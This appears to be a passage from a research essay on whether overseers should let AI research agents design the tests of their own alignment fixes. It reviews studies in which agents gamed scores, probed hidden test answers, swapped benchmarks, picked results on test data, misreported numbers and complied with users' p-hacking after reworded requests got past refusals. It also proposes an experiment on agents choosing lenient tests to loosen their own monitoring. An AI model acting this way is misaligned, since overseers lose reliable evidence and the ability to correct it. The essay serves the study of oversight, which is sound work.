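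With the 90/20 test, the charge has to be higher. A fix that has failed once has a 24% chance of passing a second run, while a new fix has a 41% chance of passing its first. If the charge is between 0.24 and 0.41, the adviser will run the test once per fix. A lower charge lets it repeat failed tests, and a higher one stops it from testing at all.

To set the charge, the overseer needs to know how much the adviser values adoption. If it valued adoption at 10, a charge of 0.06 would hardly matter. An adviser determined to get one particular fix adopted might accept any loss of reward. The overseer also has to count the runs to charge for them. Counting runs is easier than understanding them, since the overseer could charge for computing time, but the adviser would then look for ways to predict which fixes will pass using less computing time.

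An overseer can limit the number of runs without knowing the adviser's aims. If it allows at most five runs per fix and lowers the false-pass rate of each run to 1%, no more than 4.9% of failing fixes can pass. For a trial like the one in Bates and colleagues' example, keeping the detection rate at 80% under this stricter standard would require about 60% more data per run. Allowing 20 runs would require a false-pass rate of 0.25% and a little over twice the original data per run. An overseer that can verify that only one run took place doesn't need the extra data, which is a good reason to keep complete logs.

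An adviser can also get more chances by testing many different fixes once each. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) works out how the threshold should depend on the number of treatments tested. If an experiment costs the researcher *C* and tests *J* treatments, and each positive finding is worth *b*, the false-pass rate for each treatment should be *C*/(*bJ*). If the cost rises in proportion to the number of treatments, this rate stays the same. If the cost is fixed, the rate for a single treatment must be divided by the number of treatments, a standard adjustment known as the Bonferroni correction.

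Drug trials fall between these two cases. Using data on their costs, Viviano and colleagues calculated that if 5% is the right level for one treatment, the level for each treatment should be 3.2% when there are two and 2.6% when there are three, but never less than 1.4%. An AI adviser with a working test system is much closer to the fixed-cost case, because testing another fix adds little to the expense. Twenty fixes would then call for a false-pass rate of about 0.25% each. A charge for each fix tested would let the overseer keep a more lenient threshold, though it would also discourage the adviser from trying fixes that are unlikely to work but would be very valuable if they did.

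## The case for leaving test design to the AI

Each of these defences either restricts an adviser that may know better than the overseer where a fix is likely to fail, or takes time that alignment researchers may not have. An overseer might therefore do better to let the adviser design the tests and accept some risk of being steered.

### What the adviser knows about its own fix

An adviser that built a fix and watched its early training runs may know which test would expose a fault. Suppose a faulty fix fails on only one of ten kinds of task, and only the adviser knows which. An overseer that tests one kind at random misses nine in ten faulty fixes. A pass raises its confidence that the fix works only from 30% to 32%, so it rejects the fix anyway and the test is worth nothing. It would have to test six of the ten kinds to gain anything, and would then gain only 0.02.

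An adviser with a bonus below 1 would choose the right kind of task and give the overseer the full 0.30 with a single test, but one with a bonus above 1 would avoid that task and leave the overseer with 0. The overseer would also get 0 if it chose one test itself, so it loses nothing by leaving the choice to the adviser, provided it knows how little a pass may mean. Bilotta and colleagues found that in some cases full freedom is the best policy even with a biased adviser.

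### What the choice of test reveals

The overseer can also learn something from the adviser's choice before any result arrives. Suppose half of an adviser's fixes are promising, with a 40% chance of working, and half are unpromising, with a 20% chance. Only the adviser can tell them apart. The overseer offers the 90/20 test and deducts 0.4 from the adviser's reward for each run, while adoption is worth 1 to the adviser. A promising fix passes 48% of the time and an unpromising one 34%, so the adviser submits only the promising ones. The overseer gains an average of 0.12 per fix, compared with 0.13 if it tested them all, and runs half as many tests.

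Jiang's *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) analyses a more general version. The adviser has a rough private estimate of whether the fix works, and publicly chooses and pays for a test. Each test is a series of small observations that bring good or bad news, and the adviser stops when one kind is far enough ahead. Good and bad news can cost different amounts. A drug company, for example, pays more when a patient fails to recover, because it must then treat that patient with existing drugs. A start-up pays more for good news if it gives its engineers a bonus for each feature that works.

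The overseer learns more when the adviser has a private estimate of safety, as long as good news does not cost the adviser too much more than bad news. An optimistic adviser expects less bad news than a pessimistic one, so a thorough test has a lower expected cost for it. It chooses a test thorough enough that a pessimistic adviser would not copy it, and this choice reveals its estimate to the overseer. Every adviser except the most pessimistic runs a more informative test than it would if the overseer already knew its estimate. The limit on how much more good news can cost depends on the cost of bad news.

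Beyond that limit, the result can reverse. An optimistic adviser expects a lot of good news, so a thorough test is especially disadvantageous for it. Advisers with different estimates may then all choose the same test, so the choice reveals nothing about their estimates. In some of these equilibria, the test is less informative than one chosen by an adviser with no private knowledge.

Some safety tests may fall into this less favourable case. A test can end early if the model misbehaves, but a model that behaves well has to complete the whole task, so a good result takes more computing time than a bad one.

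More information does not necessarily raise the overseer's payoff. Jiang's overseer gets 0 in either case, because a pass leaves it only just willing to adopt. To benefit, it has to commit to a higher standard. In the running example, suppose the adviser could run any test with no deduction from its payoff, and the overseer would adopt only if it was at least 75% confident that a fix works. The adviser would then pass only one in seven failing fixes, and the overseer would gain 0.20.

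With such a commitment, Jiang's results also bear on how much the adviser should have to disclose. If bad news takes more resources to obtain than good news, making the adviser's early findings public hurts the overseer, because the adviser no longer has to prove its optimism with a thorough test. If good news takes sufficiently more resources to obtain, publishing those findings helps. Requiring the adviser to log every informal trial could therefore reduce what the overseer learns, although the log would still protect the overseer against selective reporting.

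Jiang's model does not cover an adviser that knows where its fix breaks. The adviser in the model has a private estimate of whether the fix works, but does not know which tests will err in its favour. In the example with ten kinds of task, the adviser does know this, and a biased adviser would use that knowledge against the overseer.

### The argument from time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that people may not be able to do enough alignment research in the time available. AI may soon do much of the work of making AI more capable. If making it safe still depends on people, who are few and slow, safety will fall behind. Carlsmith considers it extremely important to slow the development of capabilities, but worries that a long pause will be hard to achieve.

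Carlsmith proposes as a milestone an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP first and have its help with the rest. They could evaluate its work as it was produced and intervene only when they found a problem, without having to approve each step.

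People can evaluate such work by examining the research itself or the process that produced it. They can read the research as they would a colleague's, or use AI to help, for example by splitting the evaluation into smaller tasks or having two AIs debate a disputed point. They can judge the process by studying how the AI behaves on tasks they can check. If an AI trained on easy physics problems also does well on moderately hard ones, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for people to check. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do.

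Carlsmith expects these methods to work better for some kinds of research than for others. Research with a clear numerical score is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary empirical science is next, because experiments keep correcting people's ideas and so people have a good record of agreeing on results. Much alignment research is empirical, and it benefits from how fast experiments on AI models are. Conceptual research, such as clarifying a threat or assembling a case that a system is safe, is the hardest to evaluate because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it.

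Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for judging other research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those people spot the mistakes.

This is a strong argument for automating research, but a weaker one for letting the AI choose the tests. Carlsmith's optimism about empirical work depends on feedback from experiments, and an adviser that chooses the experiments controls much of that feedback. Carlsmith raises three related concerns. Reviewers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the work well, but such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A scheming AI could behave well on every task that people can check. And a mistake in a safety case may do more damage than one in capabilities research, where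 developers can usually try again.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The two Anthropic studies from 2026 show what agents can do when people give them a score to improve. Wen and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the gap between a weak teacher's performance and a well-trained strong model's the agents could close. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another account of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's work on ten known failures, reports how much of the possible improvement on safety benchmarks the agents achieved.

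| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 | 5 for each failure |
| Time | 5 days (800 agent-hours) | Up to 48 hours for each failure |
| Cost | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour | About $4 per agent-hour, excluding training |
| Agents' best score | 0.97 | 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) |
| Human comparison | 0.23, after two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours and earned $150 an hour |

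Chen and colleagues' agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, partly because their best score is the highest of about 150 noisy results.

More human direction generally didn't help. Wen and colleagues got the best results by giving each agent a different but vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. A fixed workflow hurt performance. Agents without a fixed workflow often ran a quick, small experiment to test an idea's main assumption before running full training. This behaviour is the most direct evidence in either study that AI can choose informative experiments, although it comes from development runs that the researchers did not validate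 at full scale.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

The agents also gamed the score. In Wen and colleagues' study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified these entries and concluded that automated research needs both evaluations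 that the agents can't tamper with and human inspection of methods and results.

The results carried over unevenly to new settings. Wen and colleagues' best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. A trial on a production model brought no significant gain.

Chen and colleagues' results carried over better. For all ten failures, the top method improved performance on the hidden benchmark, and the methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the failures that Sonnet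 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the trained model was nearly as well aligned overall.

The choice of tests probably contributed to this success. For each failure, people had selected three to five benchmarks from different sources. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Human test design had gaps too. To avoid fixes that damaged a model's general abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a clear drop on three standard benchmarks. But their samples were so small that they could miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

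Both studies support giving agents freedom over their methods and exploratory experiments. But neither study let the agents choose the tests that determined their final scores, so the case for allowing this still depends mostly on theory and on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

### Checking as the bottleneck

Those costs are rising in relative terms as AI makes other stages of research faster. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) states that nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question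 that AI agents raise for science policy.

Software companies have already had to decide what to do when people can't keep up with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from first human review to acceptance.

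An overseer that promises to check everything may therefore approve much of it without a careful look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar tendency in public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

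Less human review did not lead to obvious harm at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some of the best evidence for relaxing checks on routine work. But as He and colleagues point out, these measures can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. They are even weaker evidence about alignment fixes, because if a model hides a fault, people may see no reason to reverse the change.

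The need for checking falls only slowly as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who keeps checking until the expected benefit of finding another defect no longer justifies the time. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If finding a defect takes 30 minutes on average, halving the error rate therefore saves only about 21 minutes of checking per task, however high the rate was. Eventually, the AI becomes reliable enough that the worker should not check at all.

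Ending checks too early can look like progress to someone who measures only the time spent. In the same example, a worker who believes the AI makes a fifth as many errors as it really does saves 48 minutes of checking. But the extra defects that get through do as much harm as losing 120 minutes, so the worker is 72 minutes worse off. The model also assumes that errors occur by chance. If an adviser could steer the checker away from errors, finding each one would take longer.

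### Two hundred fixes and twenty tests

In the running example, an adviser proposes 200 fixes a week, of which 60 work, but the overseer can run only 20 decisive tests. If it tests 20 fixes at random and considers no others, it will find about six that work, for a weekly gain of about 6. The other 54 or so working fixes go unused.

Now suppose the adviser tests all 200 with its 3/7 test. The 120 fixes that pass include 60 that work. The overseer uses its 20 tests on fixes that passed and adopts the ten that work. It also adopts the other 100 that passed, without checking them. Its gain rises to 10, but about 50 of the fixes it has adopted don't work.

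All of that gain comes from the ten fixes it checked. Among the other 100, the 50 good fixes and the 50 bad ones cancel out, so the overseer could reject them all and still gain 10. Adopting them helps only if a failing fix does less harm than a working one does good. This could be true if the overseer would soon notice a fault in use and could undo the change. The 100 unchecked fixes would add 40 to the weekly gain if each failing fix reduced the weekly gain by only 0.2, but they would lower it by 100 if each failing fix reduced it by 3.

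When a mistake loses the overseer only 0.2, the overseer does better to adopt untested fixes than to reject them. An adviser that knew this and wanted its fixes adopted could stop testing altogether. The overseer would still gain about 35 a week, nearly six times what it gets by considering only 20 fixes. The case for letting the adviser design the tests is therefore strong for reversible improvements whose failure would do little harm, even if the adviser is biased.

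The case is also strong if the adviser is only slightly biased. With a bonus below 1, the adviser would choose a perfect test if it had one, and an overseer that adopted every passing fix would gain 60. The overseer can get some evidence about the adviser's bias by checking 20 of the passing fixes before deciding on the rest. If all 20 work, it can be fairly confident that no more than about 14% of the passing fixes are bad, because a higher share would produce 20 successes less than 5% of the time. At 14%, adopting the rest would be worthwhile unless a bad fix did more than six times as much harm as a working one did good.

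Announcing this rule in advance would also restrain a biased adviser. If one bad fix in the sample led the overseer to reject every fix it had not checked, an adviser that wanted as many fixes adopted as possible would do best to pass only those that work. In practice, the overseer would have to tolerate a few bad fixes in the sample, since even a good test passes some by mistake.

The rule gives much less protection against an adviser that cares about one particular fix. If that adviser hid one harmful fix among 60 good ones, a sample of 20 would miss it about two times out of three. The overseer should therefore adopt unchecked fixes only if it would notice and could reverse any failure, and if no single fix could weaken its ability to do either. These conditions might allow a change to how a model formats its answers, but they would rule out a change to the system that monitors the model.

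### What each defence takes in hours and delay

The table ranks the defences from 1 (least) to 6 (most) by how many of the overseer's hours they take and how much they delay research. The ranks are inferences, because the measurements come from different settings and most of the delay figures come from the models. "Measured" marks the parts observed in practice.

| Defence | Hours | Delay | What takes the time | Evidence |
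|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering tests, with automatic logs | 1 | 1 | Setting up the logs and writing plans, which the AI can do | Measured: Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods before seeing results. Inferred: the overseer's hours |
| Quota | 2 | 5 | Waiting for a batch and turning away up to a quarter of working fixes | Inferred from the model |
| List of permitted tests | 3 | 4 | Approving every new test | Inferred |
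| Imposed test for every fix | 4 | 3 | Building, validating and replacing tests, then running them on every proposal | Measured: people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study. Inferred: the delay |
| Random audit of one fix in ten | 5 | 2 | Running ten decisive tests per 100 proposals, while other fixes go ahead | Measured: fees nearly doubled in the Gujarat pollution audits, which also changed how auditors got their work. Inferred: the hours for AI research |
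| Independent check of doubtful fixes | 6 | 6 | Checking as many as 88 of every 100 proposals | Measured: AI-written code took about 20% longer to review. Inferred: the number of checks |

Automation could change this order. If software could run a decisive test, audits would take few human hours, though they might still use a lot of computing power. If an independent check were conclusive enough, the adviser would supply good evidence to avoid it, and the check would cause little delay.

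The hours may also depend on how easily people can understand the AI's work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, because agents may then find methods that work but are hard for people to follow. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand, which would make independent checks quicker without restricting which experiments the agents run.

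## How often AI research agents bend their own experiments

Each of the defences described so far takes up the overseer's time, causes delay or turns away good fixes, so they are worthwhile only if advisers really use their design power. Studies of AI research agents give some idea of how often this happens, but they measure several behaviours that are easy to confuse. An agent could pick a lenient test before it starts, run ten tests and report only the best result, report a result that no test produced, or copy the wrong number from its own files by mistake. Only the first is design power in the strict sense. The others prevent the overseer from seeing every result as it really was, and they need different remedies.

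### Choosing the test beforehand

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle so that neither system could rely on memorised answers. To solve it, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them random names, shuffled their order and asked each system to choose four. In half of the runs, they also gave the system a supposed best score so far for each benchmark, which they had made up and set higher for easier benchmarks.

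When The AI Scientist v2 was not shown existing scores on the benchmarks, it spread its choices evenly across five difficulty levels, with 18% in the easiest. When it was shown the scores, that share rose to 47%. Each condition had 1,000 runs, but only 308 runs without the scores and 350 with them produced a plan that named its benchmarks. The shift looks like a preference for easy tests, but the motive is unclear. A high existing score is harder to beat, so a system trying to make its own method look good would have had a reason to avoid the easy benchmarks. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 81% of the 1,872 runs in which it chose benchmarks, it took the first four on the list.

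An overseer learns as little from a test that is easy by accident as from one that is easy on purpose, but accidentally easy tests are much simpler to prevent. The overseer could hide the existing scores from one system and list the most demanding benchmarks first for the other.

Luo and colleagues also offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the better-looking results. When one particular measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which results looked worse on it. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

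A more worrying result came from runs designed to catch systems looking at the test answers. The researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the answers. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the benchmark with a part of it or with data it had made up, and in four of those runs it scored 97% or more. Agent Laboratory made similar replacements in two of 20 runs. Some of the finished papers did not mention the change, so an overseer who read only those papers would believe the method had earned its score on the original benchmark. Luo and colleagues think the systems' internal feedback favours whatever gets a high score quickly.

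### Picking the best result afterwards

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to decide which version to develop or report. Good practice is to make this choice on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. To check whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best version on the training and validation data was also the best on the test data. They then reversed the test scores, leaving everything else unchanged, and asked each system to choose again. Each system made 200 choices with the real scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

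| Version's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, real test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Reversing the test scores made a difference for both systems, so both select on test results. The AI Scientist v2 does this much more strongly than the other.

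This exaggerates a result more when the test is small. Suppose five methods are equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%. On a test of 100 questions, the highest of the five scores will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. With 10,000 questions, the number used in these experiments, it will be about half a point too high. Safety tests that need a long agent run or a human grader for each case are likely to have closer to 100 cases than 10,000.

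This fault comes from the systems' design, which lets the selecting model see the test scores. Some newer systems prevent this. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research agent that can see the labels for only 80% of the training data. A separate program scores the agent's attempts on another 10%, so the agent never reports its own scores. Once the search has ended, the program uses the last 10% to pick the winner.

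Other recent agents still select favourable results when they get the chance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew what they were doing. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

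An overseer who picks the best of many runs can cause the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a disproportionate share of the highest-scoring runs broke the rules of the task, and recommends auditing runs before ranking them. The agents also tuned their code on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

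### How much a reviewer can detect

Luo and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check projects for four faults: poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misuse of measures and selection on test results. For each fault, it reviewed 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults because the AI research systems rarely or never produced them.

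The reviewer was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 83% of the cases of leaked test data, up from 47% with the paper alone, and 67% of the cases of selection on test results, up from 32%.

Even then, it raised a false alarm on 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, fewer than one in four of the projects it flagged would be faulty. The logs are therefore more useful for deciding where a person should look than whether to reject a fix. Many systems don't make such a review possible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 research systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

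### Agents that gave up their better claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in the agents' favour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work on each and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of them.

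Both of the main papers were clear rejections, but the researchers found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This surprised the team, because seven of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to p-hack (try analyses until one looks significant) or cherry-pick results, and four had expected them to misreport whether an experiment had worked.

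There were only five runs, including two pilots. Even if agents cherry-picked in 45% of such projects, all five runs would be clean about 5% of the time. The agents also knew they were being evaluated. They had to produce a paper whatever they found, and some collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was itself a kind of shortcut.

An agent that honestly reports everything it did can still give an overseer weak evidence. The original authors criticised the agents for relying on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent consulted an AI reviewer that called the agent's choice of traits to study "the friendliest possible case". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers. Their final reports cited its recommendation to accept early drafts, although stricter reviewers had been far less positive.

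Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a subagent (a helper given part of the work by the main agent) invented or misrepresented a result. The researchers had specifically told the main agent to double-check, and it caught all five. This is encouraging, though a main agent could still miss errors that it tends to make itself.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Misreporting was far more common in the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, which asked nine agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers. A language model checked the integrity of all 135 submissions, and only 21 passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed these judgements to find out what had gone wrong.

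Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The code did not match the paper's description in 52% of the relevant checks, and a number could not be traced to its source in 38%. One paper, for example, claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The judge found selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks and results written directly into the code in 1%. The selective reporting figure may be too low, since Luo and colleagues found that an AI reviewer misses many such cases even with full records.

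Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had people trace 211 reported results from the agents' papers back to their files, and they found no support for 53 of them. Of these 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere. When the sample was weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, about 81% of the unsupported ones were misattributed in this way. Some papers reported a single run's result as an average over several runs, or a baseline's result as that of the new method.

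These look more like honest errors than inventions, but the categories show only where a number came from, not whether the mistake made the agent's method look better. Careless errors should make the method look better about as often as they make it look worse. If most of them made it look better, that would suggest a bias even if no single error looked deliberate.

Even honest errors make a test less valuable. If mix-ups reversed one result in ten, a perfect test in the running example would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.30. A quota or a penalty for biased tests would not recover the difference, because the adviser gains nothing from these errors. The overseer has to trace each number to the run that produced it. Searching the files for the same number is not enough, because that would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares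 the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced, but it could certify only about a quarter of all results.

Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. The judge was itself GPT-6 Astra, but a second judge built on Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked OpenAI's agents highest. The second judge passed 12 of 30 papers, while the official judge passed six of the same 30, so the exact rates depend heavily on the choice of judge.

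### When the user wants a particular answer

An agent can also bend an analysis because the person using it wants a certain result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse product experiments. The agent chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary software calculates every number in its reports. The agent therefore can't make up results, but it can still choose among true ones.

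The agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings, in "a number of sessions", but the paper gives no rate. Some users had asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, or whether there was a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. Each extra period tested adds another chance of a false positive, and an agent can test many periods in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of search.

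Whether an AI agent bends its analysis depends partly on how the request is worded. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents reanalysed four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an open request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But Daley and colleagues report that rewording the request to sound legitimate got past these refusals.

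Two further studies suggest that ability alone doesn't protect against this pressure. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), the models that did best under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed towards a particular answer. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes, second-hand, an experiment in which a request for confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, and only the choice of results to report changed.

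In alignment research, the overseer's own staff could therefore be the source of the bias. A team that hopes a fix will work may get a lenient test even from an adviser with no preference. Staff can reduce this risk with almost no effort by using a standard, neutral request and not telling the adviser which result they want.

### Models as players in the persuasion game

An adviser could deliberately exploit its power over test design only if it could work out which evidence would sway the overseer. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the persuasion model as the basis for a game between two language models. One argued for a claim, and the other rated its own view of the claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The study used 475 cases from existing collections of debates and arguments.

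The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved Llama 3.1 8B, the listener in the main experiment, by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The effect depended heavily on the listener, and a single message moved Mistral 7B, a small model, by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama.

Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding it for changing the listener's view. Over three rounds, its average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it became more persuasive to listeners absent from its training. This supports the earlier concern that rewarding accepted proposals could teach an adviser to persuade.

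However, the game leaves out the central feature of design power, which is committing to a test whose result the persuader cannot control. The persuader only writes arguments. The listeners also don't always update correctly, so some of the change in their beliefs may come from their mistakes rather than from well-chosen evidence. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to persuade, but not that they would choose the 3/7 test. Current models can easily do the few lines of algebra needed to calculate that test, but it is unknown whether they would use it without being asked.

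### What the evidence supports so far

The evidence is strongest that agents choose which results to report after seeing them, and that they yield to users. Complete logs, hidden test scores and neutrally worded requests deal with much of this and take little of the overseer's time, so they are worth having even if only a small share of agents misbehave.

The case for quotas depends on the chance that an adviser is biased enough to choose a lenient test, which nobody has measured. In the running example, the case holds only if that chance is above one in four. We can't estimate it from the AI Scientist v2's preference for easy benchmarks, because that preference may have had nothing to do with wanting approval. The clean runs in Kirgis and colleagues' study don't rule out a chance above one in four.

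None of these studies shows an AI choosing a safety test to serve its own aim. The closest are case studies on Anthropic's alignment science blog, which describe models that pursued their own motives against a user's instructions. They mention shaping an evaluation as one example, but the acts they list include mislabelling a transcript, which is misreporting rather than choosing a test. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* examined coding agents that favour their own company's models. No user asked for that preference, but it concerns which product to use. It would matter here if an agent picked its own company's model to grade a safety test because that model was lenient.

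### An experiment that would show it

Researchers could test whether agents favour lenient safety tests. They would first take alignment fixes already known to work or fail and measure how often each of several safety tests passes the failing ones. They would then give an agent a new fix and a choice of strict and lenient tests, all equally quick to run and listed in random order. They would ask the agent for the most informative test without hinting at the result anyone hoped for, and the agent would have to choose before seeing any results.

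The researchers would vary only what the fix meant for the agent. For some agents, the fix would change something neutral, such as how a model formats its answers. For others, it would loosen the monitoring of the agent's successors. If agents wanted less monitoring, those in the second group would choose lenient tests more often. The researchers could also offer a fix that removed a preference the model had tried to keep in earlier experiments. An agent protecting that preference would choose a test that working fixes often fail.

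An agent might also choose a lenient test by mistake. To check, the researchers would ask fresh copies of the agent, with no decision to make, which test was most likely to expose a faulty fix. If these copies identified the strict test equally well in both groups, but agents with a stake in the result avoided it, ignorance would not explain their choice. The researchers should also train one model to have a secret preference and confirm that the experiment detects it. Otherwise, finding no effect might only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect one.

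Each run could stop as soon as the agent had chosen a test, as many of Luo and colleagues' runs did, so a large sample would be feasible. If agents with no stake chose a lenient test 20% of the time, about 290 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among agents with a stake. The hardest part would be making the stakes believable. An agent that recognised it was in an experiment might choose the strict test every time and behave differently when a real fix was at stake.
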